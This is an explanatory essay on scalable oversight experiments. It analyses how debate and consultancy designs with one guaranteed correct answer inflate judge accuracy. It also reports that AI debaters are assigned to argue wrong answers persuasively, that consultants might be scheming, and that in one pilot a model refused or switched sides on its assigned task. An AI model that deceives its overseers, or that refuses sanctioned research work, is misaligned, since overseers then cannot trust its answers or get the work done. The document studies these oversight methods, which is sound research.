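# The guaranteed correct answer in two-option AI oversight experiments

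## Two-answer oversight experiments and how they guarantee a correct answer

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker judge can supervise an AI system that knows more, or can do more, than the judge. The judge may be a person or a less capable AI model standing in for one. The field grew out of a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train the language models behind chatbots. People score or rank a model's replies, and training makes the replies they preferred more frequent. If those people cannot tell a true reply from one that only sounds true, training rewards replies for sounding true. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, expect this problem to grow as models take on questions that their supervisors cannot check.

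The experiments mainly use two arrangements, debate and consultancy. In debate, two AI systems argue before the judge, in the standard design for opposing answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems. Its central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a debater who says something false faces an opponent who knows just as much and gains by exposing it. In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Consultancy mostly serves as a comparison for debate, because the judge hears an expert's arguments without an opponent to attack them.

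To test either method, researchers must know the correct answer so they can score the judge's verdict, but the judge must not know it, or there would be nothing to oversee. Researchers therefore use questions with known answers and put the judge at a disadvantage, either by hiding a document that the AI systems can read or by using a judge with less ability or expertise.

### Making a two-answer item

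Later experiments borrowed much of their design from Michael and colleagues, who built their items from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long stories.

1. Pick a question with a known answer. Each QuALITY question has four options, and the dataset marks one as correct. Michael and colleagues took only hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and all readers got right with unlimited time.
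2. Keep the correct option and one wrong option, and drop the other two. They kept the "best distractor", the wrong option that the dataset's annotators most often picked out as the strongest competitor.
3. Assign the sides. In debate, chance decides which debater defends which option. In consultancy, the consultant gets the correct option half the time.
4. Create the gap in knowledge. The debaters or the consultant read the whole story, and the judge sees only the short passages they quote.
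5. Ask the judge to choose. The judge reads the arguments and gives a probability for each option, say 70% and 30%.

Each item has a guaranteed correct answer, meaning that exactly one of the two answers shown to the judge is right. The answers are assigned, so the experimenter decides which one each AI system must defend. The verdict is a forced choice, in which the judge must pick one of the answers shown. Judges who state probabilities are still limited to those two answers, because the two numbers must add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "neither". Michael and colleagues explained to every judge how the items were made, so a judge who caught one debater in a clear lie could also infer something about the other debater's answer.

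Small changes to the steps can affect how easily the judge finds the correct answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also kept the best distractor as the wrong option, but ran every consultancy twice, once for each option, so that consultants argued for the correct answer exactly half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) generally kept a random wrong option. A random wrong option is probably easier to dismiss than the best distractor, and a judge who rules it out can pick the correct answer without knowing why it is correct.

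### Why experimenters want the guarantee

The most practical reason to guarantee a correct answer is that it provides clean labels. When the two answers come from an answer key, a computer can score thousands of verdicts, but if AI systems write their own answers, someone has to grade each one, and for the questions that matter for oversight, the grader must be an expert. An earlier design, called sandwiching, did involve experts, with a weaker group of people using an AI model to try to match the performance of a stronger group. Kenton and colleagues replaced the stronger group with fixed labels from their datasets and the weaker group with language models, which let them run about five million model generations.

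The guarantee also fixes the chance level at 50%. A judge who knows nothing beforehand and learns nothing from the arguments will be right half the time, so accuracy above that has to come from prior knowledge or the arguments. Michael and colleagues could check for prior knowledge because their judges stated a probability before reading any argument. In 91% of debates, that first estimate lay between 45% and 55%. The stories were obscure science fiction, and judges could almost never guess the answer beforehand.

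Balanced sides matter most in consultancy. If a consultant chose its own answer and was right 90% of the time, a judge who always agreed would score 90%, and the score would not measure judging ability. When the consultant is assigned the correct side half the time, a judge who always agrees scores 50%, as does one who always disagrees. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training on human feedback, and they acknowledged that a real model may well be right more than half the time. Kenton and colleagues called consultancy a weak baseline because this worst case is easy to beat, so a win for debate over consultancy is less impressive than it first looks.

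### What judges achieved with assigned answers

In the main experiment of Michael and colleagues, people played the AI systems, with skilled human debaters standing in for stronger future systems. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software verified as genuine. The judge could ask questions and stop at any time, with a small penalty for each extra round. Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, a difference that narrowly meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.04). The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the researchers added consultancy in June 2023, months after debates had begun, and the pool of debaters changed in between.

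When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges chose that answer 40% of the time. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant who lies badly reveals which side it was assigned. Because one of the two options is always correct, a judge who detects the lie knows that the other option is right. Overall, judges were 78% accurate with GPT-4 debates and 80% accurate with GPT-4 consultancies, so debate had no advantage there.

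The guarantee did not always hold. After each session, the debaters rated the answer that the dataset marked as correct, calling it fully ambiguous in 10% of cases, probably wrong in 1% and definitely wrong in 2%. Michael and colleagues estimated from these ratings that even a perfectly informed judge would reach only about 92.5% accuracy. The judges' task was to identify the option the question writer had marked, which on a flawed question differs from finding the truth.

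Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and still hid the story from the judge. In their strongest debaters, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a second model picked the most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds, with a limit of 900 words for the whole transcript. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. Unaided model judges therefore did no better than chance, and with a consultant they did barely better than a judge who believed everything the consultant said. Unaided people did somewhat better than chance, perhaps because the right answer can sometimes be guessed from the question and the two options.

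In the same experiments, judges became more accurate as AI debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as AI consultants did. Khan and colleagues attribute the first result to a growing advantage for the debater with the correct answer. This is encouraging for debate, but two features of the set-up probably helped. Judges could trust quotations that the software had verified, and their accuracy dropped when the researchers removed the quotations. The models also tended to concede when assigned the wrong answer, and Khan and colleagues picked the best distractor and adjusted their prompts partly to reduce this. A model assigned an answer it would otherwise reject may argue less persuasively than one that gives a wrong answer by mistake.

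Both studies used one dataset and one kind of handicap. Kenton and colleagues tested nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images, with 128 questions each. In most of these tasks the judge saw everything the debaters saw and differed from them only in ability. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants, and four models of different strength judged. Debate beat assigned-answer consultancy across the tasks.

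Debate compared much less favourably with a judge answering the two-option question alone. On tasks with a source text hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest. On text-only tasks with no hidden source, it gave GPT-3.5 a small gain and Gemini Pro 1.0 no statistically reliable gain, while the weakest and strongest judges did worse than they did unaided. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so it had little to learn from them. Kenton and colleagues also reanalysed their data for cases where a consultant or one debater would have picked its own side, but the judge still saw one right option and one wrong one.

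### A human study from October 2026

The design is still in use. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five human experiments, with 507 participants in total, and many more with model judges. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. There was no hidden document. The human judges were lay people recruited online, and the questions covered ten scientific and technical developments that most of them would not know well, such as exascale computing and black hole imaging.

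These items carry the same guarantee, although they did not come from a multiple-choice test. For each of 100 subtopics, Carro and colleagues took a true statement from a reliable source and wrote a false one of similar length and detail, and each debater had to defend one of the two. In one pair, the true statement is that the COVID-19 pandemic prevented the Event Horizon Telescope, which photographs black holes, from capturing a new image of the black hole M87 in 2020. The false one is that black-hole imaging efforts stopped that year because of the pandemic and a perceived lack of scientific progress. No domain expert verified the statements, so the guarantee depends on the researchers' own reading.

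Each participant chose a statement, read one session and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028) among those who read a debate about the same statements, and barely changed, from 51.25% to 48.75%, among those who read a consultancy. The rise does show people correcting themselves, but the final accuracy is modest. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct judges out of 92, and 92 coin flips would land at least as far from an even split as 53 about one time in six. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Model judges gave mixed results. Without beliefs planted beforehand, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% to 90.4% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

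Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue in line with a broader true or false position on the topic, because they worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same claim in different words.

### The 2018 proposal let debaters choose

In the game that Irving and colleagues described, two AI systems see the question and each states its own answer instead of being assigned one. The two answers may be the same. The systems then take turns making short statements until a limit, and the judge picks as the winner the one that gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues count it as a strength that neither system has to lie, since the rules give no player the job of fooling the judge. They also wanted the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified, an outcome that a two-answer item doesn't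 allow for.

Irving and colleagues use the example of deciding where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that a passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge only has to rank two destinations. With perfect players this is enough to find the best place on earth, because any weaker suggestion loses to a better one. Imperfect players might both miss it. If Alice then tries to switch to Hawaii, under the rules she should lose, even if Hawaii would be the better vacation, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

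In their experiment, however, Irving and colleagues assigned the sides. They used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image, declared a digit each, and then took turns revealing pixels. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. One player was made to be honest and the other to lie, so one of the two declared digits was always correct. Irving and colleagues argued that if an honest player can beat any liar, then honesty is the best strategy and training should find it. Their reason for games between people was more practical. Two human players might both be inclined to tell the truth, so one of them has to be told to lie.

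With six pixels chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time; after a debate, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the unaided judge chose among ten digits and the debate judge chose between only the two that the players had declared. Irving and colleagues also tried a version in which the liar declared nothing in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong digit. There the honest player won 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. They attributed the difference to commitment, since a liar who has named a digit cannot switch to another during the debate. But declaring a digit in advance also removes eight wrong digits from the judge's options, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

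Michael and colleagues later listed assigning answers to the debaters as a deliberate departure from the 2018 proposal. Assigning them guaranteed that one debater was defending the correct answer, so they could test whether a judge with limited access to the story could identify it. They still envisioned future training with debaters that generate their own answers.

### The cases that free answers allow

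When two AI systems write their own answers, a correct answer is no longer guaranteed, and several outcomes are possible. The question "Which numbers give 9 when squared?", whose full answer is 3 and −3, can illustrate them.

| Case | First answer | Second answer | Result of a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right | 3 and −3 | 9 and −9 | Correct or incorrect, depending on the judge |
| Both right | 3 and −3 | The two numbers at distance 3 from zero | A correct answer, whichever the judge picks |
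| Both wrong | 9 and −9 | 4.5 | A wrong answer, whichever the judge picks |
| Each partly right | 3 | −3 | An incomplete answer, whichever the judge picks |

In principle, assigned answers produce only the first row. In the second row the judge cannot be wrong, and in the third, where both answers are wrong, the judge cannot be right. The fourth is the hardest to label because it depends on how strictly the experimenter grades. Both answers are right if the experimenter accepts "3" as correct, and both are wrong if the experimenter requires both numbers. Partly correct answers can also appear in carefully constructed two-answer items. The false statement about black-hole imaging gives the pandemic as a reason, as the true one does, and wrongly adds a lack of progress, but the label marks the whole statement as false.

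## Working out how much the guarantee helps the judge

When exactly one of two answers is guaranteed to be right, a judge can score well without following the arguments closely. The guarantee changes what the judge should believe before the debate starts, and it makes a refutation of one answer count as proof of the other. The judge can also rank the two answers without deciding whether either is good enough, and one debater always has the correct answer to defend. These effects differ in size, so it helps to work them out separately.

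### What the judge should believe before any argument

Suppose a judge considers answers A and B separately, and gives A probability a of being correct and B probability b. If the two judgements are independent, A alone is right with probability a(1 − b), B alone with probability b(1 − a), both with probability ab, and neither with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The guarantee rules out "both" and "neither". The two cases that remain must add up to one, so the judge should now believe A with probability

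a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

Suppose a judge doubts both answers and sets a = 0.30 and b = 0.10. The chance that only A is right is 0.27, the chance that only B is right is 0.07, and the chance that neither is right is 0.63. The guarantee leaves only the first two cases, so the judge's probability that A is right rises from 0.30 to 0.27/0.34, or 0.79, even though the judge has learned nothing about the subject.

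Very different judges can end up at the same figure:

| Belief in A (a) | Belief in B (b) | Only A right | Only B right | Both right | Neither right | Belief in A under the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.962 | 0.79 |

This happens because the formula depends only on the ratio of the odds on A to the odds on B. In the top row, the odds are 3 to 7 on A and 1 to 9 on B, so the ratio is about 3.9 to 1. A judge who finds both answers unconvincing will report the same confidence in A as a judge who finds both convincing, as long as the ratio is the same.

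Rival answers are seldom independent. If A and B contradict each other, they cannot both be right, and the formula becomes a/(a + b). The doubtful judge's probability for A then rises from 0.30 to 0.75, and without the guarantee the probability that neither answer is right is 0.60. These figures differ a little from those for independent answers, but the jump is about as large.

Published data may not show this at all. Khan and colleagues had human judges divide their confidence between A and B in steps of 5%, up to 95%, and did not let them enter 50%. The doubtful judge would enter 80% for A and 20% for B, and so would a judge who thought A was excellent and B slightly weaker.

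### Refuting one answer

Now suppose that a debater shows B to be wrong, so that b falls to zero. The formula then gives A a probability of 1 under the guarantee, whereas A would stay at 0.30 without it if the answers were independent. Even a partial refutation that lowers the judge's belief in B only from 0.10 to 0.01 raises belief in A from 0.79 to 0.98 under the guarantee, without any new evidence for A. A bad refutation can have the same effect, so a judge who wrongly concludes that the correct answer is impossible becomes certain of the wrong one.

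Some questions can be answered by elimination without an experimenter's guarantee. If the question is whether 91 is a prime number, refuting "yes" proves "no". But if the question is which numbers give 9 when squared, refuting "9 and −9" doesn't show that "4.5" is correct. Most open-ended questions are like the second one, but a two-option item with a guaranteed correct answer lets the judge answer them by elimination too.

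The guarantee's effect is easiest to see in consultancy, where a judge who disbelieves the consultant must choose an answer that nobody has defended. Michael and colleagues paired judges with a GPT-4 consultant, and the judges were right 74% of the time when it defended the correct answer and 87% of the time when it defended the wrong one. If the sides had been evenly split, and the judges had seen only the consultant's answer and behaved the same way in accepting or rejecting it, they would still have classified about 80% of answers correctly. But they would have ended up with a correct answer only when they accepted a consultant who was right, which is half of 74%, or 37% of sessions. The other 43 or 44 points came from rejecting wrong answers, which gave the judges a correct answer only because the other option was guaranteed to be right.

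Consultancy can be useful even when the consultant is as likely to be wrong as right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer with a 50% chance of being correct. Judges who started out sceptical of mainstream views still improved their accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3% after a consultancy. Similar judges went from 62.0% to 69.0% after a debate, but the 4.7-point difference in final accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Part of the gain from consultancy probably comes from sessions in which the judge ended up disbelieving the consultant.

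A judge can also get clues from the balance of sides across sessions. If every judge met exactly as many truthful as untruthful consultants, a judge who had believed the first several would have good reason to doubt the next. Khan and colleagues therefore randomly assigned the consultant's side in each session for their human judges and accepted that some judges would see an uneven mix. They corrected for this by computing accuracy separately for truthful and untruthful consultants and averaging the two.

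Elimination might carry over from one question to another. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the debaters argued from a broader position, so a judge who rejects that position gains a clue about other pairs of statements on the same topic. The researchers tested this by having people read a debate about one pair and then choose between the statements in another. Accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%. They describe this as the benefit transferring, but they report a p-value of 1.0, so the data don't establish that it did.

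### Comparing two answers without a threshold

Psychologists studied the difference between judging one thing and choosing between two long before anyone ran an AI debate. Their main tool is signal detection theory, a 1950s model of how people make decisions from noisy evidence. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with a person on a foggy night who hears something like footsteps and has to decide whether somebody is coming. In the model, the brain combines all the clues into one number, which is higher on average when somebody is there but varies from one occasion to the next. To say yes or no, the person needs a criterion, a value above which they say yes.

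We can model a judge in an oversight experiment as giving each answer a number for how convincing it seems after the arguments. Correct answers get higher numbers on average, but the numbers for correct and incorrect answers overlap a lot. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). A judge with a d′ of 0 cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

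The comparison takes a few lines of working, in which Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below x.

1. Let wrong answers score 0 on average and correct answers d′, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.
2. Show the judge one answer, which is equally likely to be right or wrong. An unbiased judge puts the criterion halfway between the averages, at d′/2. A correct answer lands above that point with probability Φ(d′/2), and a wrong one lands below it with the same probability, so the judge is right with probability Φ(d′/2).
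3. Show the judge one correct and one wrong answer, and let the judge pick whichever scores higher. The difference between the two scores is d′ on average. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The judge is right whenever the difference favours the correct answer, which has probability Φ(d′/√2).

| d′ | One answer, right or wrong? | Two answers, which is right? |
|---|---|---|
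| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The same formulas can convert between yes/no and forced-choice results. Landy works through an observer who correctly says yes on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and wrongly says yes on 21 of 60 trials without one. That observer is right on 72% of trials and has a d′ of about 1.17. With that d′, the model predicts 80% correct in a forced choice. The eight-point difference comes from the task, and neither figure is the observer's "real" ability.

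Most of the difference between the columns in the table comes from extra evidence. A judge who sees two answers gets two scores, and the guarantee makes the second score informative about the first answer. The single-answer column already assumes that the judge has put the criterion in the best possible place. Real judges often don't, which widens the gap. For example, a judge with a d′ of 1 might be too lenient and accept anything that scores above −0.5, when the best criterion is 0.5. This judge accepts 93% of correct answers but also 69% of wrong ones, and is right only 62% of the time. When the same judge compares two answers, the leniency applies to both and cancels out, so the expected accuracy is still 76%.

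The best criterion also depends on how often the answers are correct. With a d′ of 1 and only one correct answer in five, a judge who wants the most correct verdicts should raise the criterion from 0.5 to about 1.9. According to Landy, people typically move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, and they have particular trouble when the odds are far from even. If the experimenter puts one correct answer on every screen in random order, the judge does not have to make this adjustment.

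Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give an example of how much a threshold can hide. Their judge assigns probability 0.8 to the true answer after an AI system argues for it, and 0.6 to the false answer after an AI system argues for that one. These beliefs come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 1. Both are above 0.5, so the judge sides with the AI system each time, and would score 50% in a consultancy where the AI system argues for each answer equally often. Yet the judge found the truthful argument more convincing, and could pick the right answer by comparing the two beliefs. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring this difference as the natural logarithm of the belief in the true answer minus that of the belief in the false one, which is about 0.29 here. They argue that this measures how strongly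 a method rewards honesty, whereas the judge's accuracy also depends on which side the AI system happened to take.

### Why arguments may not fit the model

The formulas assume that the two scores are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. I do not expect arguments to meet any of these conditions exactly.

Independence is the least plausible of these assumptions, because both arguments concern the same question. If a hard question makes both answers seem weaker, that shared noise cancels when the judge compares them. With a d′ of 1, a correlation of 0.5 between the scores raises forced-choice accuracy from 0.76 to 0.84. In a debate the correlation could also be negative, since a good rebuttal makes one side look better and the other worse. A correlation of −0.5 lowers accuracy from 0.76 to 0.72.

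The spread and shape of the scores depend on how the experimenter produces the arguments. Khan and colleagues kept only the most persuasive of 16 drafts, so their judges saw the top end of what the debater could write, and scores from that top end are not normally distributed. Landy also describes cases where stronger signals vary more than weaker ones. d′ itself is unlikely to stay the same between formats, because judges see each answer attacked in a debate but not when they read a single argument.

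Judges may also favour an answer because of its position on the page. Landy reports that people in forced-choice experiments often prefer one of the two intervals. Khan and colleagues found a similar bias in model judges and had them judge every transcript twice, swapping the answers the second time. Kenton and colleagues found that the bias was often stronger in debate than in their other formats. However, showing both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy, so they consider it enough to randomise the order.

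Even in psychology, experiments don't always confirm the predicted advantage. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, notes that experiments on detection, where the observer has to notice whether something is there, confirm the factor of √2, but experiments on discrimination, where the observer has to tell two things apart, sometimes do not. Weighing one argument against another looks more like discrimination, so the figures of 0.76 and 0.69 are best treated as a rough guide to the size of the effect. An experimenter who needs a precise figure should run both formats with the same judges.

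### One debater always has the truth to argue from

Prior information, elimination and comparison all concern what the judge does with the answers. The guarantee also affects the arguments, since one debater is always defending the correct answer. That debater can quote the source without misrepresenting it and can point to real mistakes in the other debater's argument.

Khan and colleagues measured the advantage of defending the correct answer by giving each model one Elo rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. In the Elo system, which chess uses, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The advantage grew with the debaters' persuasiveness. Kenton and colleagues also found an advantage for the correct side with all five of their debaters. On tasks with a hidden source text, it seemed to grow slightly with the debater's strength, but it showed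 no clear trend on the other tasks.

Debate is partly meant to have this effect, so it would be wrong to subtract all of it from a result. But it also favors debate in the comparison with consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that a win for debate over assigned-answer consultancy amounts to finding that hearing both sides is better than sometimes hearing only the wrong one.

Part of the guarantee's benefit to the judge can also come from debaters who concede. Khan and colleagues tried giving the debater with the wrong answer a separate prompt, for example with tips on how to deceive. Judges became more accurate, but usually because the debater then admitted that its answer was wrong. In another case, rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt produced concessions on an extra 3% of questions. Because one of the two answers is guaranteed to be correct, a judge who sees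 one debater concede can simply choose the other answer. Khan and colleagues note that a debater who always conceded when assigned the wrong answer would produce 100% accuracy, but that the method would be useless without labels, when the model does not know the correct answer. They therefore gave both sides the same prompt and tuned it for persuasiveness instead of judge accuracy. If both answers are wrong, a concession by one debater leaves the judge with the other wrong answer.

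### What the guarantee does not do

The guarantee does not make the judge competent. A forced choice gives 50% when d′ is 0, and the formula gives 0.50 when the judge starts with a = b. The guarantee also makes mistaken judges more confident. A judge who rates the wrong answer at 0.30 and the right one at 0.10 moves to 0.79 on the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge gained nothing from debate on tasks with a hidden source, even though it had the guarantee on every question.

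The judge must also know about the guarantee, or infer it, for it to change the judge's beliefs. Forced-choice scores depend less on whether the judge knows. A judge who has never heard of the guarantee, and who gives A a 0.30 chance of being correct and B a 0.10 chance, will still pick A when forced to choose, and will be right 79% of the time if those beliefs are accurate. Not knowing about the guarantee does affect the confidence the judge reports, and may affect when the judge stops asking questions. It matters much more when the judge can give other verdicts, because a judge with those beliefs who doesn't know about the guarantee should say "neither".

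### A checklist for a published study

Three questions settle most of what a reader needs to know about a result.

1. What did the judge know about the answers? Look for the exact wording of the instructions. Researchers can reveal the guarantee without stating it, for instance by asking which debater is correct. If judges reported probabilities, their confidence is only meaningful in the light of what they knew.
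2. Which verdicts could the judge give? If the only options were A and B, the score includes the benefit of comparison, and doubts about both answers left no trace. Khan and colleagues went further and removed questions from their human experiments where one of the options was "none of the above". A confidence scale helps a little, but a low score could mean that the judge couldn't choose between the answers or that the judge believed neither.
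3. What did rejecting one answer imply? If it made the other answer correct, elimination contributed to the score. In a consultancy, check whether the study reports accuracy separately for truthful and untruthful consultants, since that shows how much of the score comes from rejections.

Two experiments from 2026 make useful contrasts because their judges rule on a single answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge labels it correct or incorrect. Neither model has to argue against its own assessment. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concerns reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward during training. In one of its judge prompts, a debater named Alice wins if her original answer is correct and a debater named Bob wins if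 it is not, although Bob does not appear in the transcript.

| Study | What the judge knew | Possible verdicts | What rejecting an answer implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | How the researchers made the items | Probabilities for two options, adding up to 100% | The other option is correct |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | That one of the debaters is correct, or that the consultant has the correct or incorrect answer | A or B | The other answer is correct |
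| Kenton and colleagues | The same, and that the order of the answers is random | 1 or 2 | The other answer is correct |
| Carro and colleagues | That they should select the statement they believe to be correct | One of two statements, with confidence from 0 to 100 | The other statement is true |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | That they are ruling on one proposed solution | Correct or incorrect | That solution is wrong, and no other is established |
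| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | That Alice wins only if her original answer is correct | Alice or Bob | Alice's answer is wrong, and no other is established |

Accuracy figures from the top four rows are not directly comparable with those from the bottom two. Under the signal detection model, a judge with the same ability in both kinds of study, a d′ of 1, would score 76% in the first kind and 69% in the second.

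## Letting the AI systems choose or write their own answers

An experimenter can assign both answers, let the AI systems choose from a list of options, or let them write their own. If the list has two options and one is right, a consultant can pick freely between them and the judge will still have one right option and one wrong one, because the guarantee depends on the list and not on who picks from it. The guarantee fails when the list has more than two options or when the AI systems write their own answers.

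| Design | Who settles the answers | Can every answer shown be wrong? | Does rejecting one answer establish another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned answers | The experimenter | No | Yes |
| Open consultancy, two options | The consultant picks one | No, the judge sees both options | Yes |
| Open consultancy, free answer | The consultant writes one | Yes | No |
| Open debate, two options | One debater picks, the other gets what is left | No | Yes |
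| Debate only on disagreement | Each expert picks the answer it believes | Only with more than two options | Only with two options |
| Two-proposer debate | Each debater writes one | Yes | No |
| Proposer-critic debate | The proposer writes one, the critic assesses it | Yes | No |

### Assigned answers

Assigning both sides of a debate ensures that the judge hears a case for the wrong answer on every question. But whenever the model knows the answer, one copy of it has to argue for an answer it would reject.

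*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, from New York University's Alignment Research Group, describes a project that ended because of this problem. Five people who could not program had to decide which of two outputs a short piece of code would produce. One output was correct, and GPT-4 had invented the other. In each of two pilots, the judges saw ten debates and ten consultancies. They chose correctly in eight debates in each pilot, and in ten consultancies in the first pilot and nine in the second. The samples are far too small to compare the two methods, but one mistake in 20 consultancies suggests that the consultants were bad at defending wrong answers. One consultant had to argue that a function counting sentences that begin with "I" would return 1 for the text "Hello world". It cited "a unique, conceptual logic" in the code, and the judge took the vagueness as a sign that the answer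 was wrong.

For the second pilot, the researchers switched to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone. On easy questions it sometimes changed sides and argued for the correct answer. Harder questions reduced the refusals, but the debater with the correct answer also made more mistakes. The researchers concluded that the high consultancy scores made the test invalid, because they never had a persuasive dishonest model to test the judges against. Every question still had a guaranteed correct answer, but that did not make the arguments for the wrong answer persuasive.

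### Open consultancy

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the consultant choose which answer to argue for, even if it might be scheming (secretly working against the people using it).

1. The consultant picks one of two options and writes a justification.
2. A non-expert reads both and states how likely the option is to be correct.
3. The consultant receives that probability as its reward in training.
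4. On new questions, people take the consultant's pick as the final answer, and no judge is involved.

The argument is that a consultant trained this way gains most by picking the side it can argue more convincingly. If the truth is easier to argue for, the consultant will argue for the truth, whatever its motives. For example, the judge described by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gives 0.8 to a defended true answer and 0.6 to a defended false one, and scores 50% with assigned sides. Under open consultancy, the trained consultant earns a higher reward by picking the true answer, so it is right every time. But if the two figures are swapped, the consultant is wrong every time, while assigned consultancy still gives 50%. Roger accepts this, and answers that anyone who knew the judge's impressions were worthless on a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI system. That is true,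 but in practice nobody knows which questions the judge is misled on.

The main question is therefore whether true arguments convince a lone judge better than false ones. A commenter on the post doubted that they do. Someone who knows no mathematics might accept a plausible proof that √3 is rational and, in a separate session, an equally plausible proof that it is irrational. If they saw both proofs together, they could accept only one, and the commenter thought that debate gets most of its power from that comparison. Roger conceded that open consultancy will probably do worse than debate for very capable systems, but said that the point where this starts to matter is an empirical question.

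Roger also argues that open consultancy can beat debate. Suppose the consultant supports its answer with quotations and does not know that the judge reads only Spanish. If one quotation in ten is in Spanish, a debate judge answers those questions correctly and guesses on the rest, so it is right 55% of the time. The consultant cannot tell which quotations the judge will understand, so its best policy is to argue for the true side every time, and its picks are 100% correct. This result depends on step 4, because the judge only supplies the training signal and never has to decide an answer. An open consultant can also work through a long calculation before committing to the result. A model with an assigned side has a reason to avoid honest working, because that working would count against it half the time.

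A researcher from the earlier debate and consultancy experiments replied that debate also has an open version, in which a trained model would defend the answer it thinks most likely to win against the one it thinks next most likely. That seems to be the fairer comparison, but the model picks both answers, so they might both be wrong when there are more than two possible answers.

### Open debate, and what judges did with free choices

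Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and introduced open debate. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, picks one of the two options, and the other, the antagonist, must defend the remaining one. One of the two options is still guaranteed to be correct, but the experimenter can now test whether the judge accepts a strong model's answer when the model has chosen wrongly, which is what matters if the verdicts are to be used to train that model.

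The researchers reused the sessions with assigned sides instead of running new ones. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, then counted a consultancy as open if the consultant had defended the model's answer. In each debate, they labelled the debater defending that answer the protagonist. This relabelling doesn't alter the transcript or the verdict, so it cannot change overall debate accuracy. It only allows the results to be split between questions the model would have got right and questions it would have got wrong.

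When the model chose its own answer, it was right on 88% of questions in the tasks with a hidden source text, 84% in the text-only tasks without one, and 71% in the task with images. Judges' accuracy was high when the consultant had chosen correctly and low when it had not. Kenton and colleagues describe judges as equally convinced by the consultant in both cases. In open debate, judges were slightly less accurate than with a consultant when the protagonist was right and much more accurate when it was wrong, although they still did better with a right protagonist than with a wrong one.

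Overall accuracy mixes these two effects. On tasks with a hidden source, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, and weaker judges were less accurate with debate. A method can catch more mistakes and still be less accurate overall. To use invented but plausible figures, judges might side with an open consultant 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong, and with the protagonist in an open debate 80% of the time when it is right and 50% when it is wrong.

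| How often the model chooses correctly | Accuracy, open consultancy | Accuracy, open debate | Accuracy of a judge who always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 77.2% | 75.2% | 84% |
| 80% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 80% |
| 71% | 66.8% | 71.3% | 71% |

The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, is 90% for consultancy and 50% for debate in every row. Either method can be more accurate, depending only on how good the model is at the task. When the model is usually right, the judge who always agrees is at least as accurate as both methods, but has a false positive rate of 100% and is useless for training.

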